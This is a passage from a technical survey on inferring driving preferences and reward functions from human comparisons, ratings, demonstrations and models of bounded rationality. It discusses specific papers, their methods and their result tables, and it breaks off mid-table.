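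In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 such queries about driving and another 150 about throwing a ball. Their driving preferences fell into two groups. A single set of weights had to account for all 150 of a person's answers, so the results would not show whether someone had become more impatient halfway through.

### Asking why

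If a passenger picks the merge ahead of the van, the comparison doesn't show whether they like speed or just don't mind the van. After each comparison, Basu and colleagues ask which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assume that people are more likely to name a feature the more it contributes to the difference in reward between the two trajectories. A feature's contribution is the size of its weight times the difference in that feature.

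Under the weights (2, −1), speed contributes 0.6 to the difference between A and B and closeness contributes 0.4, so the passenger names speed with a probability of 55%. Under (1, −2), the contributions are 0.3 and 0.8, and the probability of naming speed is 38%. Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are known. If the passenger picks A and names speed, the probability of (2, −1) therefore rises from 50% to 68%, whereas the comparison alone would raise it to 59%.

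The extra gain in this example arises because the model counts "speed" as new evidence, although it adds almost nothing to the first answer. A is faster than B but closer to the van, so a passenger who picks A can hardly give closeness as the reason. With the seven features that Basu and colleagues used, several could favour the chosen trajectory, which would make the reason much more informative. They mention an alternative model in which a feature is a probable reason only if it favours the right trajectory, but they chose to assume independence so that a person who got the comparison wrong could still name the right feature.

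They tested the idea on simulated users with 20 different true rewards and up to 40 queries. When the algorithm also used reasons, it assigned the true reward a higher probability and produced driving that scored better under that reward. In a laboratory study, people preferred the car trained with reasons and reported a better experience training it. Users could also answer "I don't know", and the algorithm chose questions to make this answer less likely.

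Naming a feature works only if the passenger's reason is on the list. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) also object that comparisons do not let people explain their preferences, so they infer the reward from feedback in ordinary language instead. Bıyık describes a simpler extension in which people rate how strongly they prefer one trajectory on a scale.

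### Starting from demonstrations

A few demonstrations can replace the uninformative prior. The researcher first fits a distribution over weights to the demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons, so early questions aren't wasted on weights that nobody would have. However, any errors in the demonstrations carry over into the prior. A person who concentrates on one aspect of a task may neglect another, and the fitted weights will then suggest that they don't care about it.

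*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robot arms. Its method sorts the features into three groups. For features the person handled consistently, it keeps the estimate from the demonstrations. For features the person neglected, it discards that estimate and treats every weight as equally plausible. For features irrelevant to the task, which a language model identifies from a task description, it sets the weights close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing queries by information gain automatically leads to queries about them.

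In simulations with one or two neglected features, this prior improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, compared with using the demonstrations as they were. The largest improvement in any condition was 30.8%, after four questions.

Merker and colleagues also told people which feature each question was about and asked them to focus on it. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected prior and these explanations each improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the participants answered according to a reward function that the researchers had given them, and the method received the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test how well the method would learn what people themselves want.

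The simulations also showed a drawback of directing people's attention. With one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but results got worse as the number of questions grew. Answers about a single feature don't show how important it is compared with the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the feature over the rest, which is the trade-off the weights are supposed to express. A passenger told to think only about braking could show that they prefer gentle braking without revealing how much time they would give up for it.

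### Rewards that are not weighted sums

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) models the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which trajectories with similar features tend to have similar rewards. When a passenger prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the estimated reward rises for trajectories like A and falls for those like B, and it remains uncertain for trajectories that resemble neither. Unlike a weighted sum of the same features, this reward can be highest at a moderate speed.

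The extra freedom of a Gaussian process makes the passenger's answers less informative about unfamiliar situations. With a weighted sum, a preference for 100 over 90 kilometres per hour implies a preference for 140 over 130, other things being equal. A Gaussian process makes a much weaker prediction about the higher speeds, so the passenger may have to answer more questions, but the weighted sum's prediction could easily be wrong in this case.

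A Gaussian process still needs features, so if an engineer leaves out braking, the reward function can't depend on it. A neural network can learn features from data, and Merker and colleagues note that a language model can suggest them from a description of the task. Learned features could include something the engineer forgot, but they are harder to check because a weight on a learned feature, unlike a weight on speed, has no obvious meaning.

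### Asking during the drive

The methods so far ask questions before the car uses the reward. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the car asks while driving, when the answer would affect what it does next. In one example, the car comes up behind slower traffic without knowing how aggressive its driver is, and asks whether it should slow down or overtake. Asking would be of little use if every plausible reward led to the same manoeuvre, even if the weights were very uncertain.

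In simulated driving, this approach needed fewer queries than either of the two comparison methods, and its driving scored significantly better. Real people then took part in the same experiments and rated whether the questions came at important moments, offered reasonable options, and helped the car adapt to the person answering. Questions asked during a drive are about situations the person is really in, but a busy junction leaves little time to think.

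### Labels from a passenger's emotions

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, infer a passenger's preferences without asking questions. They assume that a car can measure the passenger's emotions throughout a ride and that, of two rides, the passenger prefers the one with the higher average emotion score. The scores then determine the preference between each pair of rides, so the passenger doesn't have to remember and compare them. The rest of the method uses the familiar exponential choice formula, a Bayesian update and the volume-removal rule from 2018.

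The reward has three learned weights, for speed, motion sickness and smooth acceleration. Motion sickness builds up over a ride, so the planner predicts it with a separate model adjusted to how susceptible the passenger is. Mo and colleagues fix the weight on collision risk in advance instead of learning it, and a separate safety system overrides the planner when it predicts a collision. With all three learned weights in use, none of the simulated rides ended in a collision, but the safety system and the planner's fallback sometimes exceeded the intended limits on how sharply the car moved.

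The passengers were simulated by three formulas, each at three levels of susceptibility. Alice's emotion score is the speed of the car. Bob's score rises with speed and falls with acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey's score rises with speed as long as she feels well, but drops by more than a thousand when her sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. For each of the nine cases, the car made 256 learning rides of up to a minute on a simulated motorway and updated its weights after every eight. The table compares emotion scores on four test rides, first with equal weights and then with the learned ones.

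| Passenger | Susceptibility | Weight on speed | Weight on sickness | Weight on acceleration | Mean emotion before | Mean emotion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Low | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 17.34 | 18.82 |
| Alice | Medium | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 19.82 | 20.07 |
| Alice | High | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 17.94 | 19.84 |
| Bob | Low | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 15.43 | 15.49 |
| Bob | Medium | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 15.85 | 15.10 |
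| Bob | High | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 13.78 | 14.09 |
| Zoey | Low | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Zoey | Medium | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Zoey | High | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.75 | −33.25 |

The average score improved in seven of the nine cases, but several of the gains were tiny, and four test rides is a very small sample. In two of Alice's three cases, only one of the four rides improved, but by enough to raise the average.

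The learned weights don't reliably show what the passengers mind. Bob's formula penalises sickness equally at every level of susceptibility, yet the learned weight on sickness falls from 0.81 to 0.03 when he is most prone to it. Mo and colleagues explain that hard acceleration also causes sickness, so rides bad on one feature tend to be bad on the other, and different weights can account for the same preferences. The same problem arose in the dense traffic. Here the method chooses which rides to compare, but only from rides the car has already made. When Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment with only two of the three features, each two-feature version scored highest in four cases, and the full version in only one.

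Zoey's bad result has a different cause. In one of the four test rides at high susceptibility, her sickness peaked at 1.079 and stayed above the threshold for 7.75 seconds, which was enough to make her average bad. A weighted sum can penalize sickness more heavily, but enough extra speed can always outweigh a little more sickness. Zoey would not accept that trade-off near her threshold. A firm limit on predicted sickness would suit her better, but the method cannot learn one from her answers.

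Mo and colleagues state that they assume the passenger's underlying preference stays the same throughout each learning experiment. They add that changing preferences would require modeling the change or giving less weight to old comparisons. The assumption is true by construction for simulated passengers. A real passenger would spend more than four hours in the car to complete 256 one-minute rides, probably over many days, and might prefer a different driving style when late for work.

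## Neural reward models for driving and whose judgments train them

Mo and colleagues fitted three weights per passenger, on features they had chosen. A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a network that takes in a trajectory and its surroundings and outputs the reward as a single number. Such a network can represent a sharp threshold like Zoey's without anyone designing a feature for it. But it needs far more comparisons than one passenger would sit through, so engineers usually collect a fixed set of pairs in advance instead of choosing each query for one user. The labels can come from people, another AI model or a formula.

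### Fitting a network to a fixed set of pairs

The choice formula stays the same, but the rewards in it now come from the network. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If the network gives the merge ahead of the van (A) a reward of 1.2 and the merge behind it (B) a reward of 1.0, it predicts A with a probability of 55%. The loss is 0.60 if the label says A and 0.80 if it says B. Training raises the reward of the labeled merge and lowers the other, and the gradient on each reward is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gave the label. The gradient is therefore 19 times as large for a label that the network gave a probability of 5% as for one that it gave 95%.

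Training produces a single network, not a distribution over possible rewards, so the result doesn't show where the labels were too sparse to determine the reward. The network can also memorise its training pairs, and engineers often stop training early to limit this.

### Fine-tuning the driving model

Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-Drive*, used a reward model to improve a driving model. The driving model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible five-second future for the car and its neighbours. They first trained it to reproduce 450,000 recorded stretches of driving. The car can generate 16 futures and follow the one the reward model scores highest. Engineers can also use these scores to train the driving model by reinforcement learning, so that it generates better futures.

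In each round of this fine-tuning, the driving model generates a batch of futures and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If the batch consists of A, B and waiting for an empty lane (C), with scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, the results are about +0.9, +0.5 and −1.4. The update then makes A and B more probable and C less so. Doubling all the scores would leave these results unchanged, because the standard deviation would double too.

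Huang and colleagues limit the size of each update and penalise futures that stray from the recorded human driving. Otherwise, the driving model can drift towards trajectories unlike any in the training pairs, where the reward model may be badly wrong. The table gives the planning score, out of 1, on the nuPlan benchmark for a car that picks the best of several futures.

| Fine-tuning steps | Planning score |
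|---|---|
| 0 | 0.851 |
| 500 | 0.844 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 |
| 1,500 | 0.846 |
| 2,000 | 0.812 |

They suggest that scores decline after 1,000 steps because the driving model exploits the reward function. Only one of the four fine-tuning lengths did better than no fine-tuning, and they picked it using the same scores they report, so the true gain may be smaller than the gain in the table.

### Optimising the driving model directly

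Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It treats the change in the driving model's own probabilities as the reward:

implied reward = k × log(new probability / old probability)

The constant k controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose the model originally gives A a probability of 46% and B 37%, and training changes these to 50% and 35%. With k = 1, the implied rewards are 0.08 and −0.06, and the choice formula predicts that a person picks A over B 53% of the time. Training applies the cross-entropy loss to these implied rewards and adjusts the driving model until the rewards predict the labels well.

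This is simpler, because the model doesn't have to generate and score new trajectories during training. But the labels then apply only to the trajectories in the data set, whereas a reward model can also score ones that the driving model produces later. A separate reward model is also easier to test with sanity checks like those of Knox and colleagues, and the car can use it to choose between candidate trajectories while driving.

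### Labels from human raters

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public data set from the self-driving company Waymo, with human scores for trajectories in rare and difficult situations. It contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each. Waymo published the scores for the 479 validation segments and kept the test set scores hidden for a competition.

For each segment, a rater finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision. Software generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment and narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be appropriate, and scores each from 0 to 10. The rater starts at 10 and deducts two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

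These scores are human judgments, but the rubric leaves little room for raters' own preferences. Waymo decided that a safety fault lowers the score as much as one needless brake and one hesitation combined, while the raters mostly decided which faults had occurred. A hurried passenger and a nervous one could both follow the rubric faithfully and give the same scores.

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of raters or a rule for settling disagreements. The data set has one score per trajectory, so a researcher can't tell whether everyone would give a trajectory an 8 or whether the 8 is a compromise between a 6 and a 10.

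Xu and colleagues score a new driving model by comparing its trajectory with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. If it is close enough to a rated trajectory, it gets that trajectory's score. At higher speeds, "close enough" after three seconds means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. Beyond that, the score falls quickly, so a car 4.8 metres ahead of a trajectory rated 8 gets about 5. The best match counts, and the final score is never below 4. A model that copies a trajectory rated 1 therefore gets the same 4 as one that finds a good solution unlike any of the three.

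The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) compares the rater score with simulations in which other road users react to the car. The score agreed with the simulations on the best trajectory 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the usual measure, distance from the recorded drive. Waymo ranked competition entries by the rater score, and one team also used it as the reward for fine-tuning its model, Poutine, which scored 7.99. A second model, AutoVLA, used distance from the recorded drive as its reward and scored 7.56. A third, HMVLM, scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its choice of reward, but the models also had different training data.

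*The Ethical Decision Head* used actual pairwise choices to train a neural reward model, but from only two raters, both from a college population and without formal ethics training. A driving model trained partly on this reward picked the action that minimised casualties in 42.5% of test scenarios, compared with 90.3% without the human feedback. The researchers attribute the difference to the raters favouring self-sacrifice over minimising casualties. Two raters are too few to show whether this preference is common.

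### Labels from a vision-language model

Gen-Drive's reward model was trained on 250,000 labeled comparisons, 50 for each of 5,000 scenarios. Labeling that many by hand would take an enormous amount of work, so Huang and colleagues automated it. Simple rules settled the pairs in which one plan clearly failed, for example by crashing or leaving the road. GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images, judged the rest using a front-camera picture, a map view of each plan, and the planned positions and speeds. It could choose either plan or rate them equally good.

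| Use of the reward | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None, one future generated | 0.826 |
| Rule-based score picks from 16 futures | 0.809 |
| Learned reward picks from 16 futures | 0.851 |
| Fine-tuned with rule-based score, one future | 0.855 |
| Fine-tuned with learned reward, one future | 0.863 |

The learned reward did better than the rule-based score in both uses, but an entirely rule-based planner scored higher still, at 0.912. Huang and colleagues point out that the planner's designers had optimised it for this benchmark's measures.

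The benchmark doesn't show whether GPT-4o judges plans as a passenger would. In the example Huang and colleagues print, GPT-4o prefers one plan partly because its speed and direction change more, which it treats as a sign of responding to traffic. A passenger prone to motion sickness might choose the other plan. One example can't show how often people would agree with GPT-4o, though Huang and colleagues call such evaluations reasonable.

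### Preferences without a choice

In some recent work, "preference" refers only to the form of the data. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a planner that chooses among 256 candidate trajectories. A simulator grades each candidate on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The reward combines these grades with a measure of similarity to human driving. The researchers keep the quarter of candidates closest to the recorded human trajectory. They label candidates with rewards above one threshold desirable and those below a lower threshold undesirable, and use the rest as a reference point.

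The planner then learns through a method related to direct preference optimisation that doesn't need paired examples. Fine-tuning raised its benchmark score from 88.3 to 89.6 out of 100. The benchmark computes that score from the same five grades, so the gain shows that the planner got better at satisfying the rules. Human drivers produced the recorded trajectories, but nobody chose between candidate trajectories.

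Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, use the pairwise loss to learn how dangerous a situation is. Their comparisons come from how events unfold before crashes and near-crashes, from contrasts between dangerous and normal driving, and from physics. The "winner" of each pair is the more dangerous situation. The mathematics is the same as for a reward model, but the output measures risk and doesn't measure how much risk a passenger would accept for a faster trip.

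In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used labels based on lap times and driving statistics to try to teach three driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For the fast style, they collected 56 solo drives and labelled 1,429 pairs by which member had the shorter lap time. For the aggressive and timid styles, they collected 79 drives in traffic and labelled 118 pairs using indicators such as collisions, leaving the track and attempts to overtake.

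The reward in these experiments was a weighted sum, not a neural network, and most of its weights were fixed. The researchers learned only the weight on progress for the fast style, and the weights on overtaking and collisions for the other two. They wanted to compare cross-entropy with a loss of their own, Soft-TAC, which applies equally to networks. For a pair whose rewards differ by d in favour of the labelled winner, it is

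loss = 1 − tanh(α d)

where α sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference. This loss levels off when the reward is badly wrong about a pair. With α = 1 and d = −3, the pair pulls with a force of about 0.01, compared with 0.95 under cross-entropy. Soft-TAC in effect gives up on labels that the reward can't explain.

Muslimani and colleagues trained six racing agents per learned reward type and tested them with all 552 cars in the game.

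| | Game's default reward | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: weight on progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Fast: lap time in seconds | 276.0 | 277.7 | 270.7 |
| Fast: incomplete laps | 5.0 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| Aggressive: weight on overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive: penalty for collisions | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Timid: weight on overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid: penalty for collisions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

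For the fast style, cross-entropy stalled at a low weight because a subset of pairs that the reward ranked wrongly cancelled out the effect of the others. Soft-TAC's advantage over cross-entropy was less clear for the other styles. Its aggressive agents left the track significantly more often than cross-entropy's, but the differences between the two methods' timid agents fell just short of significance. Soft-TAC's aggressive agents collided more, left the track more, tried to overtake more and finished in better positions than its timid ones. Compared with agents trained on the default reward, however, they collided more but did not try to overtake significantly more or finish significantly better.

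The experiment used measurements of driving to define the styles, produce the labels, help select the agents to test and evaluate the results. It shows that training on comparisons can give a car a measurable driving style, but it doesn't show that a person would recognise the result as the aggressive driving they had in mind.

### Instructions and user profiles

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) personalises a driving model without asking anyone to compare trajectories. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One network turns each person's profile into a list of numbers, the user embedding, and another does the same for stretches of their driving. Training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same person and less similar otherwise. The driving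 model receives the user embedding as an input, and fine-tuning rewards it for acting as that person did.

A passenger can also give an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". For this part, the reward is

R = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

GPT-5 proposes the weights, preferred speed, and safety and comfort limits for each instruction and scenario, and experts then review them. The weights therefore reflect what a language model and some experts think a hurried passenger wants. The table compares this version with a fixed-weight version and with SimLingo, the model Wang and colleagues started from.

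| Model | Instruction | Speed (m/s) | Travel time (s) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 7.66 | 25.4 | 65.8% |
| SimLingo | Conservative | 7.21 | 33.0 | 65.6% |
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 7.86 | 19.7 | 71.0% |
| Fixed weights | Conservative | 7.75 | 22.5 | 71.1% |
| Adapted weights | Aggressive | 7.72 | 26.9 | 67.4% |
| Adapted weights | Conservative | 6.18 | 47.4 | 71.6% |

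Adapting the weights gave the instructions a much larger effect, mostly by making the conservative car slower. The aggressive car was no faster than the car with fixed weights, and it succeeded less often.

To test the profiles, the researchers trained on 25 drivers, held out five for testing and reported results for two drivers from each group. They sorted all the drivers into clusters by driving style and checked whether the model's driving fell into the right person's cluster. It did on about 92% of test routes for the two training drivers and 83% for the two held-out drivers. There were three routes in each of four scenario types, so 92% is 11 routes out of 12. For a comparison method, the rate was between 25% and 58%. Ten evaluators rated how closely the model's driving resembled each person's own, and the averages ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

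Matching a driver to the right cluster doesn't distinguish that driver from others in it. Both tests also measure how closely the car's driving resembles the driver's own, but the driver may prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do, as Basu and colleagues found.

### Many people, one reward

Pooling raters' answers helps when they differ mainly because of mistakes. *The Ethical Decision Head* notes that a larger pool would average out the idiosyncratic judgments of its two raters. But pooling also averages out real differences in taste. Suppose raters choose between merging ahead of a van (A) and merging behind it (B). Half have weights (2, −1) on speed and closeness, and the other half have (1, −2). The first half pick A 55% of the time and the second half 38%, so A wins about 46% of the pooled comparisons. A network fitted to the pooled answers gives B a slightly higher reward,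 and a car that follows it merges behind the van for everyone, including the passengers who prefer to go ahead.

Pooling can also make disagreement look like indifference. If half the raters choose option A over waiting nine times out of ten and the other half do so once in ten, A wins 50% of the pooled comparisons. The network then gives both options the same reward, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

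A loss that tolerates noise represents minority preferences worse than cross-entropy does. If 70% of raters choose A over B and 30% choose B, cross-entropy is minimized at a reward difference of about 0.85, which preserves the 70:30 split. Soft-TAC, a noise-tolerant loss, keeps pushing the two rewards apart, as if the 30% had made a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues list reconciling the differing preferences of several experts as future work.

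Recording who gave each answer lets researchers fit a separate reward for each person, but this requires much more data. When Muslimani and colleagues did this for two simulated robots, they used ratings to derive an average of 5,700 pairs per annotator for one robot and 9,900 for the other. A shared network with a user embedding needs less data from each person, and a mixture of reward functions can be used to look for groups without knowing who answered. Knowing who answered still doesn't separate the answers a person gave when calm from those they gave in a hurry. *Drive My Way* avoids that problem only when the passenger tells the car they are in a hurry.

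## The assumption that choices are noisily rational

Noisy rationality assumes that drivers' errors are random. If a driver sometimes leaves too much room and sometimes too little, the errors largely cancel out over many recordings. Systematic errors go in the same direction every time, so a reward function fitted under this assumption treats them as preferences, and more data doesn't correct the mistake.

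Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes the same slower one four days running. If the reward is known to depend only on the length of the route, a noisily rational model still predicts the fastest route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation, so four days on the slower route make a fifth more likely. Their method requires a known reward. When the reward is unknown, a noisily rational model fitted to the four days can easily explain them as a preference for the slower route.

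### A short-sighted driver

Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow car just before their exit. Overtaking adds 0.4 to their speed over the next four seconds, but then they have to brake hard and cut back across to the exit, which adds 0.5 to a feature for hard braking. With weights of 2 on speed and −3 on hard braking, overtaking is worth 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 compared with staying behind. A driver who considered the whole manoeuvre would overtake 33% of the time. This driver looks only four seconds ahead, so they notice the gain of 0.8 but not the loss of 1.5, and overtake 69% of the time.

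A researcher who applies the choice formula to the whole manoeuvre needs a reward difference of +0.8 to explain the 69%. If one of the features counts overtaking, a weight of 1.5 on it raises the difference to +0.8, and the driver seems to enjoy overtaking. Without that feature, the fitted weight on speed could rise from 2 to 5.75, or the driver could appear not to mind hard braking at all. Adjusting the rationality coefficient would not explain the 69%, because under the true weights the formula never gives the worse option more than a 50% chance.

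A car that planned with the fitted reward would repeat the mistake before exits. It would also tend to overtake on open roads when doing so saved no time, which the driver never wanted.

### Misjudged risks

Drivers often don't know how a manoeuvre will turn out. The usual approach multiplies the reward of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, assumes that people distort both the rewards and the probabilities before they do this. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used it to predict what drivers do at a yellow light. The perceived value of a reward R is

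v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses

If a and b are below 1, the difference between losing $400 and losing $500 feels smaller than the difference between losing nothing and losing $100. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. The perceived weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. For losses, the exponent δ replaces γ. When there are more than two outcomes, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities and uses the differences between successive results as weights. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1 and put the weighted total into the usual exponential formula, so people still choose noisily, but based on distorted values.

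Thirty online participants were asked to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a light that had just turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The chance of the light turning red was 5% or 95%. Depending on the question, participants were told this chance, saw how often the light had turned red for 380 earlier cars, or got no figure. They answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

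Most participants stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of red was 95%, but at 5% accelerating had the higher expected reward. Prospect theory can explain why most still stopped at 5%. Suppose the late fine is $50, a and b are 1, and both γ and δ are 0.7. Accelerating costs $25 on average, half as much as stopping. But people then weight the 5% chance as if it were about 11%, so the risk of a ticket feels like a loss of about $56 and stopping looks cheaper.

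Kwon and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions were from the participants' choices, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. Prospect theory scored −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. The whole advantage came from the 5% case, where noisy rationality could do no better than predict an even split. Prospect theory has six adjustable parameters and noisy rationality has one, so some of its closer fit to a few percentages is expected. But no value of noisy rationality's parameter would make it predict that most people stop when accelerating is better.

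The experiment measured prediction using a reward that the researchers had specified. Calling the stops a mistake assumes that participants cared only about the two fines. Some may have disliked running red lights, in which case stopping was a preference. A researcher inferring the reward from the same answers could fit them with either distorted probabilities or a larger penalty for running the light.

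### Guessing what the other driver will do

Whether a driver merges ahead of a van depends on what they expect the van to do. Suppose merging ahead has a closeness of 0.6 if the van keeps its speed and 0.2 if it brakes. A cautious driver, with weights (1, −2) on speed and closeness, merges ahead instead of behind 38% of the time if they expect the van to keep its speed, and 57% if they expect it to brake. A bolder driver, with weights (2, −1), who expects the van to keep its speed merges ahead 55% of the time. A cautious driver who expects braking is therefore almost indistinguishable from a bold driver who doesn't, judging by how often they merge ahead.

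In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) tried to infer drivers' rewards and how drivers reason about each other. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and maximises immediate reward. A level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0 and responds to what such drivers would do, a level-2 driver assumes they are at level 1, and so on. Drivers at level 1 and above choose between responses with the exponential formula.

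Nobody can observe a driver's reasoning level, so the algorithm starts with all levels equally likely and updates their probabilities after each recorded action. It then adjusts the reward weights to make the recordings more probable, averaging over the levels, and repeats both steps. Tian and colleagues applied it to recordings of real traffic in a forced merge, with 30 interactions for fitting and 15 for testing. They compared it with two simpler models, one in which every driver reasons exactly one level deep and one in which the leader and follower are fixed in advance.

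| Model of the interaction | Correct decisions to yield or not | Distance from the recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 0.93 | 10.86 |
| Everyone reasons one level deep | 0.73 | 17.38 |
| Fixed leader and follower | 0.60 | 24.02 |

With 15 test interactions, the middle column probably corresponds to 14, 11 and 9 correct. The sample is small, but the differences are large.

All three models used the same recordings and the same features (progress, comfort and safety), but each inferred different preferences for the drivers. With inferred reasoning levels, the merging driver balanced the three features, and the driver already in the lane cared mainly about progress and comfort. When the model assumed that everyone reasoned one level deep, both drivers seemed to care mostly about comfort and safety. With fixed roles, the weights for the driver already in the lane depended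 on the random starting point of the fit, so some runs emphasised safety and others progress.

Tian and colleagues find their result plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the merging driver. The method's better predictions make the result more credible, but the drivers' true rewards are unknown, so the researchers could not check the weights against them. The method also assumes that a driver's level stays constant during an interaction. Tian and colleagues noticed in the recordings that drivers sometimes seem to compete briefly at the start over who will dominate, which a constant level cannot represent.

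### How far ahead drivers look

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied short-sightedness directly in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They used recordings of 47 people playing a driving game in which the score rose with the square of their speed. The game ended when a player crashed, ran out of fuel or overtook every other car.

Kim and colleagues started from adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. A reward network learns to tell recorded actions from those of a simulated driver, while the simulated driver learns to maximise that reward and so becomes harder to tell apart from the recordings. In the standard version, the simulated driver takes all future reward into account. Kim and colleagues instead trained four simulated drivers that share one reward but add it up over 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 or 4.8 seconds.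 Each uses a learned estimate of the reward after that, so even the driver with the shortest horizon can still take some account of a distant exit. Another network sets how much weight each of the four gets in a given situation.

The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the player's in traffic scenarios not used for training. Players chose from five actions.

| Model | Accuracy |
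|---|---|
| Full foresight | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth, 2.4 seconds | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, constant within an episode | 0.675 |
| Mixture of depths, changing with the situation | 0.718 |
| Copying the players' actions, no reward | 0.794 |
| Rule based on time to collision, no reward | 0.794 |

Among the models that learn a reward, the one with changing foresight did best, and about half of its gain over the model with full foresight came from letting the depth of foresight change during an episode. This doesn't show that the players' foresight changed, because the network that chooses between the four simulated drivers was fitted directly to the players' actions, and any extra freedom of that kind should improve accuracy. Copying the players' actions did better still, but it gives no information about what they valued.

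Assuming full foresight had little effect on the learned reward. The rewards learned with full and with changing foresight had an average correlation of 0.857, about the same as between two training runs of a single method. So, at least in this game, a wrong model of planning can predict actions noticeably worse and still give a similar reward.

The inferred depths are less reliable. The model gave more weight to deeper planning when there was a car ahead, and this shift was larger in players who described themselves as more impulsive (a correlation of 0.29). However, the size of the shift agreed poorly between training runs (a reproducibility of 0.17 to 0.28). Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by deliberately changing how far ahead people plan, for instance with time pressure. This test would also matter to researchers studying changing preferences, because a driver who plans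 less far ahead under pressure can look like one whose priorities have changed.

### What a wrong model of the driver costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and known biases and then tried to recover the rewards. They described the biases as changes to the Bellman update, the standard formula for planning ahead:

value of a situation = highest, over all actions, of the expected (reward now + γ × value of the next situation)

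Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Lowering it or repeating the update only a few times makes the person short-sighted. Distorting the probabilities of the next situation makes them optimistic, pessimistic or overconfident about how much they control. Distorting the reward gives a simple version of prospect theory, and replacing "highest" with a noisy choice gives noisy rationality.

A driver's bias can help the researcher infer the reward if the researcher knows what the bias is. In one test, a simulated driver merges in traffic with one of four possible rewards. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars under all four, so watching them reveals almost nothing about their reward. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot. On average,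 the researcher assigned the true reward a probability of about 50% for a driver who planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, the same as guessing evenly among the four.

These results depend on knowing how far ahead the driver plans. When Chan and colleagues wrongly assumed noisy rationality, their inference was often worse than keeping the initial guess. The driver near the exit shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher considers two rewards equally likely, the true one and another that adds 1.5 for overtaking, and sees the driver overtake on seven of ten approaches. The table shows what the researcher concludes.

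| Assumption about planning | Chance of overtaking under the true reward | Chance with the bonus for overtaking | Probability of the true reward after ten approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
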